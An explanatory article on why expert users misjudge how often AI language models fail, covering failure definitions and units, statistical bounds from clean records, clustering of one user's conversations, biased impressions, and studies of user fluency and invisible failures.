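# Why expert users misjudge how often AI models fail, and how to estimate it better

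## What a failure rate measures and whose experience it describes

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks on their own as agents. How often they make mistakes matters to the companies that release them, to regulators and to anyone deciding whether to rely on one. Much of what people believe about how often models fail comes from personal experience. When someone who works with a model all day says it hardly ever fails, others take this as a fact about the model.

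Such a remark usually implies less about the model's other users than it seems to, because it describes one person's requests, on that person's subjects, judged by that person's ability to spot errors. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). People who mainly write in a language other than English make up over half of the active users on ChatGPT's individual plans, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). If each of those 1.2 billion people held one conversation a week, a failure in one conversation per thousand would happen 1.2 million times a week, and most heavy users would still rarely see it.

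### Failures, and who counts as an expert

A failure is a response or action that is wrong or harmful, needlessly refuses a request, or strays from the user's goal, under a definition that the person counting has stated. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use, counted in a stated unit such as messages, conversations, users or agent runs. Deployment means all real use of a released model by all its users.

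The definition of failure can change the measured rate by orders of magnitude. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI model to label 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users got free access in return for sharing them. Their broad definition of failure included confident wrong answers, plausible answers to a question the user had not asked, and conversations the user abandoned. By that definition, 63% of the conversations contained a failure. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for a much narrower category, exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe form, a serious potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in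 a thousand. The first rate is more than 600 times the second, but they do not conflict because they measure different things.

They also concern different models. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 single-message requests from the collection. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, using the same definition of failure and the same labelling method. An expert's impression from two years ago is therefore evidence about a model that few people still use.

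Even with a fixed definition of failure, someone has to decide whether a given response meets it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes the failure from the procedure for judging it, since the procedure can miss failures or count acceptable answers as failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. Such disagreement alone may explain a difference of a few percentage points between two people's estimates.

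An expert user is someone skilled at using AI models, who may or may not be expert in the subject of the conversation. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) measured only skill with AI, or fluency, using signs in the conversation such as refining a request or questioning an answer. It did not measure what users knew about the subject. Fluency mostly affects what the model is asked and what happens after a poor answer, while subject knowledge affects whether the user can recognise that the answer is poor. A pharmacist who has barely used a chatbot may immediately spot a wrong dose that a programmer who runs agents all day might accept. The blog post *Why do people have such dramatically different experiences using AI?* (2025) gives a first-person example. The writer mostly uses AI on fairly familiar subjects, where errors are quick to see, and admits to having no idea whether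 an AI's tax advice would be accurate.

### How the unit changes the answer

A company and a critic can truthfully publish very different failure rates for the same model if the company counts failed messages and the critic counts users who meet a failure. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains a failure, and that each conversation has ten replies, only one of which goes wrong when the conversation fails. The failure rate is then 0.1% per conversation and 0.01% per message, and the company could publish the second figure. If failures are independent, a user who holds 500 such conversations a year has a 0.999^500, or about 61%, chance of meeting none. The critic could therefore report that about 39% of such users meet at least one failure in a year.

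The yearly figure depends heavily on the assumption that failures occur independently. If all the failures instead fell on 2% of users, perhaps people in a particular kind of trouble, and one in twenty of their conversations failed, the overall rate per conversation would still be 0.1%. But those users would each see about 25 failures a year, and everyone else would see none. Nobody could distinguish the two situations using only the rate per conversation, and an expert outside the 2% would see no failures however long they used the model.

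Figures OpenAI published in October 2025 illustrate this, though they count kinds of conversation, not failures by the model. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicidal thinking, they were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the user figure covered explicit signs of planning or intent while the message figure also covered implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so the ratio between them means little.

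The choice of unit also affects how much weight each person gets. A rate per user counts everyone once, while a rate per message counts people in proportion to how much they write, and established users write more. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. A rate per conversation doesn't account for length, and long conversations offer more chances to go wrong. In their study of fluency, Potts and Sudhof found that success became less likely as the number of turns rose, even after they adjusted for task difficulty. Comparing the rate per conversation for an expert's long working sessions with the rate for other people's quick questions is therefore partly a comparison of length.

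No single unit for measuring failure suits every purpose. Zhao notes that one request and one reply may be the natural unit for a simple labelling service, whereas settling a billing dispute takes several turns and succeeds or fails as a whole. Two failure rates are comparable only if they use the same unit.

### The rate in deployment and the rate an expert sees

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Two people can run the same program and see it fail at different rates because one of them more often does something that triggers a fault. Engineers therefore describe use with an operational profile, which lists the requests and conditions that occur in practice and how often each occurs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applied this idea to language models and treated reliability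 as dependent on users' behaviour. For a simple program, Zhao calculates the probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of all the requests on which the program fails.

For a chatbot nobody can list every request, and the same request may succeed once and fail the next time. But an analyst can group requests into kinds and use an average failure rate for each. The failure rate in deployment is then

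R = Σ w · r

where w is the share of all use that belongs to a given kind, r is the failure rate within that kind, and Σ means adding up over all the kinds. The shares sum to one, and both w and r must use the same unit.

A long list of known failures is therefore poor evidence about R. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced on average once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that surfaces every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many. An expert who has collected a hundred strange failures may likewise have found only rare ones, which add little to R.

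What an expert sees follows a similar sum with different contents:

E = Σ v · r′ · d

Here v is the expert's own mix of uses, r′ is the failure rate for each kind of use, given how the expert asks, and d is the chance that the expert notices a failure when one occurs. E equals R if the expert uses the model for the same things as everyone else, asks in ways that lead to failures equally often, and notices every failure. Otherwise, E equals R only if the differences happen to cancel.

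E can realistically be lower or higher than R. It is lower when the expert brings subjects on which the model is dependable, words requests in ways that avoid failures, or overlooks errors. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found, for instance, that more active users of Bing Copilot bring more professional topics and fewer casual ones. E is higher when the expert works on subjects where the model is weak, or sets it harder tasks than other people do within the same subject. Potts and Sudhof found signs of failure in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations, compared with 24% of the least fluent users'. The fluent users had also taken on harder tasks and pointed out more of the failures.

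Skill at spotting errors cannot by itself raise E above R, because d is a probability and never exceeds one. An expert who catches every error has removed one reason for underestimating the failure rate. That expert will still report more failures than a less attentive user with identical conversations, and may seem pessimistic as a result. The forum post *The bias still making some experts underestimate LLMs* argues that a fixation on flaws leads some very skilled users to rate models too low. This can happen, but only through something the formula leaves out, such as counting harmless quirks as failures or remembering bad answers better than good ones.

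### An invented example with three topics

The following numbers are invented to show how large an error a difference in topics alone can produce. In this example, every conversation with the model is technical, general or personal. The expert asks questions the same way as everyone else and notices every severe failure, so only the mix of topics differs.

| Kind of conversation | Severe failure rate | Share of all use | Contribution to R | Share of the expert's use | Contribution to E |
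|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 0.003% | 90% | 0.009% |
| General | 1 in 5,000 | 60% | 0.012% | 9% | 0.002% |
| Personal | 1 in 200 | 10% | 0.050% | 1% | 0.005% |
| All | | 100% | 0.065% | 100% | 0.016% |

Severe failures occur in about 1 in 1,540 conversations across the population, and in about 1 in 6,300 of the expert's. The expert's rate is accurate for the expert's own use, but it is too low by a factor of four as an estimate for everyone. Almost all of the difference comes from personal conversations (third row), which make up a tenth of all use and produce 77% of the severe failures. The expert has hardly any conversations of this kind.

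If careful wording halved the expert's failure rate on every topic, and the expert noticed only half of the remaining failures, the two effects would multiply and E would drop to about 1 in 25,000, roughly one-sixteenth of R. A counsellor whose conversations are 10% technical, 30% general and 60% personal would instead overestimate R. Using the same model in the same month, the counsellor would meet a severe failure about once in 330 conversations, nearly five times the population's rate. The two experts could disagree about the model even if both had read their own experience correctly.

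R can also change while the model stays the same. If personal conversations grow from 10% to 15% of use at the expense of general ones, R rises from 0.065% to 0.089%. This makes real trends harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common over a year of user feedback on Claude, and suggested that a shift in who was giving feedback might explain the increase. As in the invented table, the problem was more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

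### Evidence that reaches beyond one person

Correcting an expert's impression means finding better values for the terms in the two sums, and researchers have four main sources for them. Red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model fail, shows what can go wrong but seldom how often, because the testers pick difficult cases. OpenAI warned that error rates on its own hard test conversations do not represent average traffic. Usage logs, the records of real conversations or agent runs, let analysts count failures across many users, provided that the classifier, the model that labels each conversation, can recognise a failure. In replay, developers give a new model the opening of past real conversations and grade its replies to estimate a failure rate before release, much as Potts and Sudhof did on a small scale with their 2,000 old requests. For tests on representative samples, researchers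 recruit people in the same proportions as they appear among the users, which adds wording, subjects and blind spots that an expert's own conversations lack.

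## Checking how much your own record of use can show

An expert who has held 2,000 conversations with a model and seen no severe failure has evidence about how often the model fails. The conversations are a sample, and the absence of severe failures in it makes a high failure rate implausible but doesn't rule out a low one. Simple arithmetic gives the highest rate that remains plausible, but it relies on assumptions that one person's record of use rarely meets.

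### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, and n conversations in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate still compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

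Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If you have seen no failures in n conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. The approximation is good once n passes 30. For 2,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is 3/2,000, or about 1 in 667. If the true rate were higher than that, you would see no failures in 2,000 conversations less than one time in twenty.

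Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the same reminder to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their own series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can exclude only complication rates above about 3%.

In the invented three-topic example, severe failures occurred in 1 of every 1,540 conversations across the population. At that rate, 2,000 conversations would contain 1.3 severe failures on average, but would have a 27% chance of containing none.

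| Clean conversations | Highest rate not excluded | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,540 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 94% |
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 72% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 | 27% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,667 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 0.2% |

The expert would need about 4,600 clean conversations to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,540. At 40 conversations a week that takes more than two years, and the model will probably change before then.

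A single failure also leaves the rate very uncertain. If one of the 2,000 conversations had failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 39,000 to 1 in 420 (a 90% interval). An expert who has seen one alarming failure therefore knows little more about the rate than an expert who has seen none.

Fifty clean conversations give an upper bound of 1 in 17 for the rate of severe failures, but it would be a mistake to plan as though that were the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to be cautious can backfire when they are used in further calculations. It recommends combining the record with whatever else is known, which for a language model might include published failure rates for similar models.

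We can also ask how far a clean record should shift someone's belief between two particular failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does this for safety tests by comparing the probability of a clean result under each rate. Between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean trials shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 10. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean trials shift them by a factor of only 1.3. The expert's 2,000 conversations fall between these cases. The chance that all of them would be clean is 27% if the failure rate is 1 in 1,540, and 52% if it is half that. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 34%.

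All these figures assume that the expert would have noticed every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked for events, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If an expert notices only half of the failures, the bound for 2,000 conversations doubles to 1 in 333.

### Why 2,000 conversations may count as ten

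One person's conversations are not independent. They share a line of work, a language, habits of phrasing and account settings, and twenty in a row may concern the same project. If the model handles that person's kind of request well, the two-thousandth conversation adds little to what the first few hundred showed.

Survey statisticians measure this likeness with the intra-cluster correlation, written ρ. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the proportion of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. Here each group is one user's conversations. The value of ρ is 0 when knowing who held a conversation does not help to predict whether it failed, and 1 when all of a user's conversations turn out the same way. In the earlier example, where 2% of users met all the failures, ρ is about 0.05.

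The loss of information depends on ρ and on m, the number of conversations per user. It is known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would carry the same information. For 20 users with 100 conversations each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 2,000 conversations carry as much information as about 183 independent ones. If all 2,000 were clean, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 61, instead of 1 in 667.

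That bound is rough because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no severe failures. A fuller calculation has to assume how failure rates vary between users. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for probabilities that differ from person to person, the bound is about 1 in 150. At a true rate of 1 in 1,540, the 20 users together would have a 74% chance of seeing no severe failures, compared with 27% if their conversations were independent.

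Correlation within groups inflates the standard error more when each group has more observations. With ρ at only 0.01, ten observations per group raise the standard error by 4%, but 1,000 observations per group more than triple it. A single expert's conversations all belong to one group. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect for one person with 2,000 conversations is 200.9, so the whole history is worth about ten independent conversations as evidence about the population. Further conversations would hardly help, since this number can never exceed 1/ρ. In the extreme case where all members of a group are identical, *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that measuring a second member adds nothing.

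The expert cannot work out ρ from personal history either, because ρ describes how users differ and that history covers only one user. A clean record could mean that the model rarely fails anyone or that the expert is among the fortunate 98%. The bound of 1 in 667 therefore applies only to how often the model severely fails on this expert's own requests.

Even that narrower claim needs some care, since conversations within one project resemble each other too. Designers of AI tests have a similar problem when they put each question to a model several times. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, endorses averaging the answers to each question and counting each question as one data point. An expert can do something similar by counting projects as well as conversations. Two thousand clean conversations spread over 40 projects are much weaker evidence about the next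 project than 2,000 clean conversations from separate projects would be.

### Why an impression is not a count

The calculations so far assume that the expert has kept a count. Most people who say a model hardly ever fails have not. They are giving an impression, and experiments have found several ways impressions of AI models go wrong.

People predict how a model will do on new questions by generalizing from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 test tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. They were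 more likely to revise after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. A model trained on the judgments estimated the average chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

These inferences often fail because skill at one task is a weaker sign of skill at related tasks in a language model than in a person. One of the models tested, Llama-2 70B, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got basic arithmetic wrong. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), an article about the research, participants were good at predicting whether a person who had answered one question correctly would also get a related one right, but much worse at predicting this for a language model.

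Vafa and colleagues also concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences, but the evidence for this is weaker. GPT-4 came last of eight models when the imagined user required 99% confidence before relying on an answer, but the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. Each judgment was also based on a single answer, so the study is better evidence of how people form a first impression than of what they believe after years of use.

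What people hear about a model beforehand also affects their impression of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Each person first saw a page giving a model's name, release year and ability scores. A third saw a description of the model they were about to use, a third saw a stronger model described, and the rest saw a weaker one. They then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write a job application message and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

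Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. On a five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use, the first group gave a rating of 4.21 and the second 3.96, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations. After three tasks, both groups' ratings had moved towards the model's real ability, but the gap had narrowed without closing. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had used, not on what the page had told them.

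Neither frequent chatbot use nor comfort with AI detectably changed the size of the effect, although a study of this size could have missed a modest difference. In the task with initials, people who expected a stronger model also sent more messages and shorter ones. Expectations can therefore change the conversations as well as the user's opinion of them.

Morabito and colleagues also found that changes in people's ratings were predicted by whether the model had met expectations and how confident people had come to feel in working with it, but not by the quality of the work. This does not mean that people ignore quality, because someone who correctly expected a strong model and got strong work from it had no reason to change a rating. The measure of quality was also noisy. The AI model that graded the work agreed only weakly with human raters (a correlation of 0.30), and the raters agreed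 only weakly with one another. Participants rated intelligence and usefulness after a single session, and nobody asked them how often the model had failed.

Better evidence about experienced people comes from a randomized trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Most developers who used AI worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

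| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by the developers beforehand | 24% less |
| Estimated by the developers afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The measured slowdown has a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts predicted no better than the developers. Economists forecast a 39% reduction in completion time, and machine-learning specialists forecast 38%.

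The developers predicted reasonably well how long each task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which they could only estimate by imagining how long the same task would have taken without it. Someone estimating a failure rate from memory has a related difficulty, because they can't remember failures they never noticed. However, the study measured speed rather than reliability, and it covered 16 people working on large, mature projects with the tools of early 2025.

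METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second experiment, reported in February, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, but METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others.

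The follow-up is therefore good reason not to assume that AI still slows such developers down. But it doesn't cast doubt on the 2025 gap between felt and measured speed, because that comparison involved the same people, tasks and tools. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents still reported large gains, with a median threefold increase in their own speed. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, and METR suspects this is because they had the 2025 gap in mind.

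### Keeping a record that supports a count

An expert can replace the impression with a count at moderate cost. The following procedure borrows its main precautions from the developer trial.

1. Write down what counts as a failure, and whether the unit is a message, a conversation or an agent run, before looking at any results. "A factual error that would have changed what I did" is a workable definition for one person's use. Decide at the same time what to do with doubtful cases and harmless quirks. Then write down a guess at the rate, so that the impression and the count can be compared later.

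2. Log every use. Exporting the product's own history is better than saving interesting examples, because people save what strikes them. Drug safety has the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, official guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to decide how common a side effect is. Include conversations that ended early, and note tasks that never went to the model because it seemed likely to fail. The held-back tasks in METR's second experiment show how much a record can lose in this way. One participant in the first trial, writing on domenic.me, describes a more complete record: 19 tasks listed in advance, with a written report on each, whether or not it involved AI.

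3. Pick conversations from the log with a random number generator and check each one against an outside source, such as a reference work, a calculation or a test of the code. Rereading an answer to see whether it still sounds right will miss the same errors as before. If possible, have a person who knows the subject grade some of the conversations without seeing the first grades.

4. Report the number of failures, the number of conversations checked and a range. Give the number of separate projects too, along with the model version, the dates and a short description of the work. Start a new count when the model changes.

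Suppose that an expert has logged 2,000 conversations, guesses that 1% contain a failure, and spends an afternoon or two checking a random 200. The expert finds a failure in 12 of them, so the estimated rate is 6%. If the conversations are roughly independent, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 10%. The guess was much too low, at least for this expert's own use.

You would learn almost nothing about severe failures from the same sample. If none of the 200 conversations contained one, the upper bound on their rate would be 1 in 67. Checking all 2,000 and finding none would lower it to 1 in 667, which is still more than twice the population rate in the invented example.

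## Allowing for how experts prompt and what they notice

Even a careful count of the failures an expert sees depends on how that expert uses the model. People skilled with AI models give them more information, correct them more often and check more of their output. In the earlier formula for what an expert sees, these habits change r′, the failure rate for each kind of use given how the expert asks, and d, the chance that the expert notices a failure. Some of these effects increase the number of failures an expert sees and others reduce it, and two large studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree about whether skilled users encounter more failures or fewer.

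### How the way of asking changes the result

Suppose two tenants want to know whether a landlord may keep their deposit. The first types only that question. The model assumes the wrong country and confidently gives an answer that is correct there but not where the tenant lives, and the tenant closes the window. The second tenant names the country and pastes in the relevant clause of the contract. When the reply overlooks the clause, this tenant objects, gets a better answer, and then looks up the law it mentions.

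Naming the country prevented a failure. The objection came after a failure had occurred, but it exposed the failure and gave the model a chance to correct it. Looking up the law could reveal an error that the conversation alone would not. So on the same question, the careful tenant runs into fewer failures and notices a larger share of them.

Users have to supply context partly because models often fail to ask for it. Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 old single-message requests that ChatGPT had originally answered. ChatGPT went ahead without asking a clarifying question that seemed necessary in 39.5% of its replies, compared with 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are rough because the models that labelled the replies often disagreed about which ones had this problem.

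Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, analysed 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January for its *AI Fluency Index*, all with several exchanges. In 85.7% of them, the user built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. Users in these conversations were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users in the rest, and four times as likely to point out missing context. The sample excluded people who asked only one question, so it is weak evidence of how common these habits are among all users.

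One person's habits can also vary with the task. In the 12% of conversations that produced something like a document, an app or code, users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify a format (14.5) than in other conversations. But they were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1). Some of them may have checked the work outside the conversation, by testing the code or showing the draft to a colleague. If they didn't, an expert who mostly builds things with AI may give excellent instructions and still miss errors in work that looks finished.

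Ordinary users have also changed how they prompt. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English-language prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. The share of prompts that spelled out what the user wanted the model to do was 14.9 percentage points lower in 2025. The study did not measure whether this made the answers worse, and newer models may be good enough at guessing the goal to prevent that. Even so, an expert who learned to write long, explicit prompts in 2023 may now prompt less like ordinary users than they did then.

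Other users do not necessarily catch up with experts as they gain experience. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 users through 140,000 chatbot sessions and found that each person's way of writing to the chatbot formed early and then stayed fairly stable.

### Do skilled users meet more failures or fewer?

For *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof sampled 1,000 English-language WildChat conversations per month from May 2023 to July 2025. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the user's fluency in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high, and the complexity of the task from 1 to 5. They also used it to check for 17 kinds of skilled behaviour, such as refining a request step by step, and seven kinds of unskilled behaviour, such as passively accepting an answer.

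About 27,000 conversations went through this process. Potts and Sudhof then excluded two groups that would have distorted the comparison: 4,335 conversations built on a viral recipe for writing image-generator prompts, and 1,654 that seem to have come from a bot in a gaming chat. The results below come from the remaining 20,969. A failure is invisible if the user gives no overt sign of having noticed it.

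| | Highest fluency | Lowest fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with at least one failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of the failures that were invisible | 22.1% | 85.6% |
| Average task complexity (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Complaints can be a misleading measure of failure. Multiplying the first two rows shows that the most fluent users reacted to a failure in about 50% of all their conversations, and the least fluent in about 3.5%. Judging by those reactions alone, the most fluent users would seem to meet failures 14 times as often as the least fluent, but the real ratio is less than three. Conversations whose failures were entirely invisible were more common among the least fluent users, at 21% compared with 14%.

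Anthropic (2026) reported what looks like the opposite result in the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude. In one week in February, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people only within the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when it also allowed for the choice of model, the type of use and the country.

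### Why the two results are compatible

Fluent users in WildChat failed more often largely because they attempted harder things. Potts and Sudhof separated the effects of skill and difficulty with a regression, a formula fitted to the data that predicts success from several factors at once. If p is the probability that a conversation contains no failure, their result is approximately

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.087 + 0.111F − 0.517C − 0.236T

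where F is fluency from 1 (minimal) to 4 (high), C is task complexity and T is the number of turns. (The full formula also has a term for the number of skilled behaviours, which made almost no difference, and an adjustment for subject area.) Fluency has a positive coefficient, so it makes success more likely when complexity and length stay the same. Complexity and length have negative ones.

Putting numbers into the formula shows how fluent users can have the advantage on every task and still fail more often overall. The complexity scores below are averages for the least and most fluent users, but the numbers of turns are invented.

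| Task | Lowest fluency | Highest fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity 1.5, one turn | 23% fail | 18% fail |
| Complexity 3.1, six turns | 69% fail | 62% fail |

The fluent user does better in each row, by five to seven points. But if novices mostly hold conversations like those in the top row and fluent users mostly hold ones like those in the bottom row, the figures become 23% for novices and 62% for fluent users, close to the 24% and 64% that Potts and Sudhof observed.

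In Anthropic's data, by contrast, longer-standing users seem to have brought somewhat more of the tasks on which Claude tends to succeed, since their advantage shrank when Anthropic compared people doing the same task. Account age is also a cruder measure than fluency, because someone may have used Claude for a year and asked only for recipes.

The two studies also define success differently. Potts and Sudhof counted a conversation as successful only if it contained no sign of failure. Anthropic had Claude judge whether the conversation as a whole succeeded. If an expert spots a wrong formula in a spreadsheet and gets the model to fix it, Potts and Sudhof would count the conversation as a failure, but Anthropic would probably count it as a success.

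The raw results point in opposite directions, but after controlling for task difficulty or type, both studies find that skilled or experienced users do better, by roughly three to seven percentage points. On this evidence, good prompting makes an expert's failure rate somewhat lower than other people's on the same tasks, but not by enough to explain a tenfold difference in how often two people encounter ordinary failures. Neither study measured the effect of skill on rare, severe failures, which could be larger or smaller.

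### Weak points in the comparison

The fluency ratings have a problem because the user's skill and the model's failures are both judged from the same conversation. People rarely refine or correct an answer that was right the first time, so the same person might look like a novice when the model answers correctly and like an expert when it makes a mistake.

This alone could make fluent users appear to fail more. Suppose that all users are equally skilled and 30% of conversations fail. In half of the failures, the user corrects the model, and the labelling model rates that user as highly fluent. It gives the same rating to 5% of the users whose conversations went well. Failures would then make up 81% of the high-fluency conversations and 18% of the others. Rating each user's fluency in one set of conversations and counting their failures in another would avoid this problem.

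The regression does not fully solve this problem, because it holds the number of turns fixed, and failure can make conversations longer. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked students to submit ChatGPT conversations with a note on how each had gone. Among 194 conversations from 25 students, the students reported failures in 30% of those with follow-up messages and 12% of single exchanges. Failed conversations averaged about six user turns, and successful ones about three. The notes suggest that many of the long conversations were attempts to get around a misunderstanding. The students chose which conversations to submit, so the percentages are not failure rates for students in general, but they suggest that people often keep writing because something has gone wrong.

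In Potts and Sudhof's formula, about one and a half extra turns cancel the advantage of the highest fluency level over the lowest, so the estimated benefit of skill is sensitive to how the analysis treats conversation length. The complexity ratings have a similar weakness, because Sonnet 4.5 assigned them after reading the whole conversation, and a simple task that went badly may have looked complex by the end.

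Anthropic's comparison avoids these problems because nothing in a conversation can change when the user signed up. It is therefore the stronger evidence that experienced users do better, though it does not show that experience is the cause. The longer-standing group is missing people who found Claude unhelpful and stopped using it within six months, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could explain part of the result.

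Dropout could account for the whole gain. If half of all new users bring work on which 75% of conversations succeed, and the other half bring work on which 55% do, the average is 65%. If 57% of the second group then quit within six months and everyone in the first group stays, the average among those left rises four points to 69% without anyone having learned anything. Comparing people within the same task makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because two people can bring easier and harder versions of the same task. Zhu and colleagues also found that how much people explored early on was strongly correlated with whether they kept using the chatbot, so the people who stay may have been different from the start.

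A model also judged success in both studies. Anthropic (2026) explained in the January edition of the Economic Index that it gets such measures by asking Claude set questions about anonymised conversations. The conversations show whether a user seemed satisfied, but often not whether the answer worked. If novices accept more wrong answers without comment, Claude may wrongly count more of their conversations as successes, and the true gap between new and experienced users would be larger than 4 points. But experienced users may state their goals more clearly, which would help Claude recognise that an answer met them.

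The age of the models matters most for the WildChat results. The models in the fluency study ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, to GPT-4.1-mini, the newest. Newer models fail much less often on the same requests, so the 64% and 24% are out of date as failure rates. The gap between fluent and other users may have narrowed if models now need less guidance, or fluent users may have moved on to harder tasks. Anthropic's figures from February 2026 suggest that a gap in success still existed then.

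### Failures that leave no trace in the conversation

Potts and Sudhof took their method of finding failures from their earlier paper, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. The figures here come from the paper's second and latest version, because the overall failure rate differs between versions. Three models first tag each conversation turn by turn with 63 possible signals, 50 about the AI's behaviour and 13 about the user's, such as a factual error, a missed intention or a user's expression of frustration. A final model is then given only a short summary of these tags, without the conversation, and judges whether a failure occurred and whether the user reacted to it.

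Potts and Sudhof chose this method because it made their labelling models agree more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict 86% of the time when they read the conversation itself and 94% when they worked from the summary. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.62 to 0.84.

That improvement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both models read the same summary. They agreed much less on the tags that went into the summary, with a kappa of 0.49 for whether the AI had made a factual error and 0.70 for whether the user had corrected it. The labels are therefore more reliable for how users reacted than for whether the AI was wrong, and even when two models agree, both can be mistaken.

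Of the conversations with a failure, 79% contained only invisible failures, 12% only visible ones, and 9% some of each. Three types of invisible failure were the most common:

- The user leaves without getting what they needed and without complaining. Potts and Sudhof call this the walkaway, and it was the most frequent type.
- The model gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant to ask.
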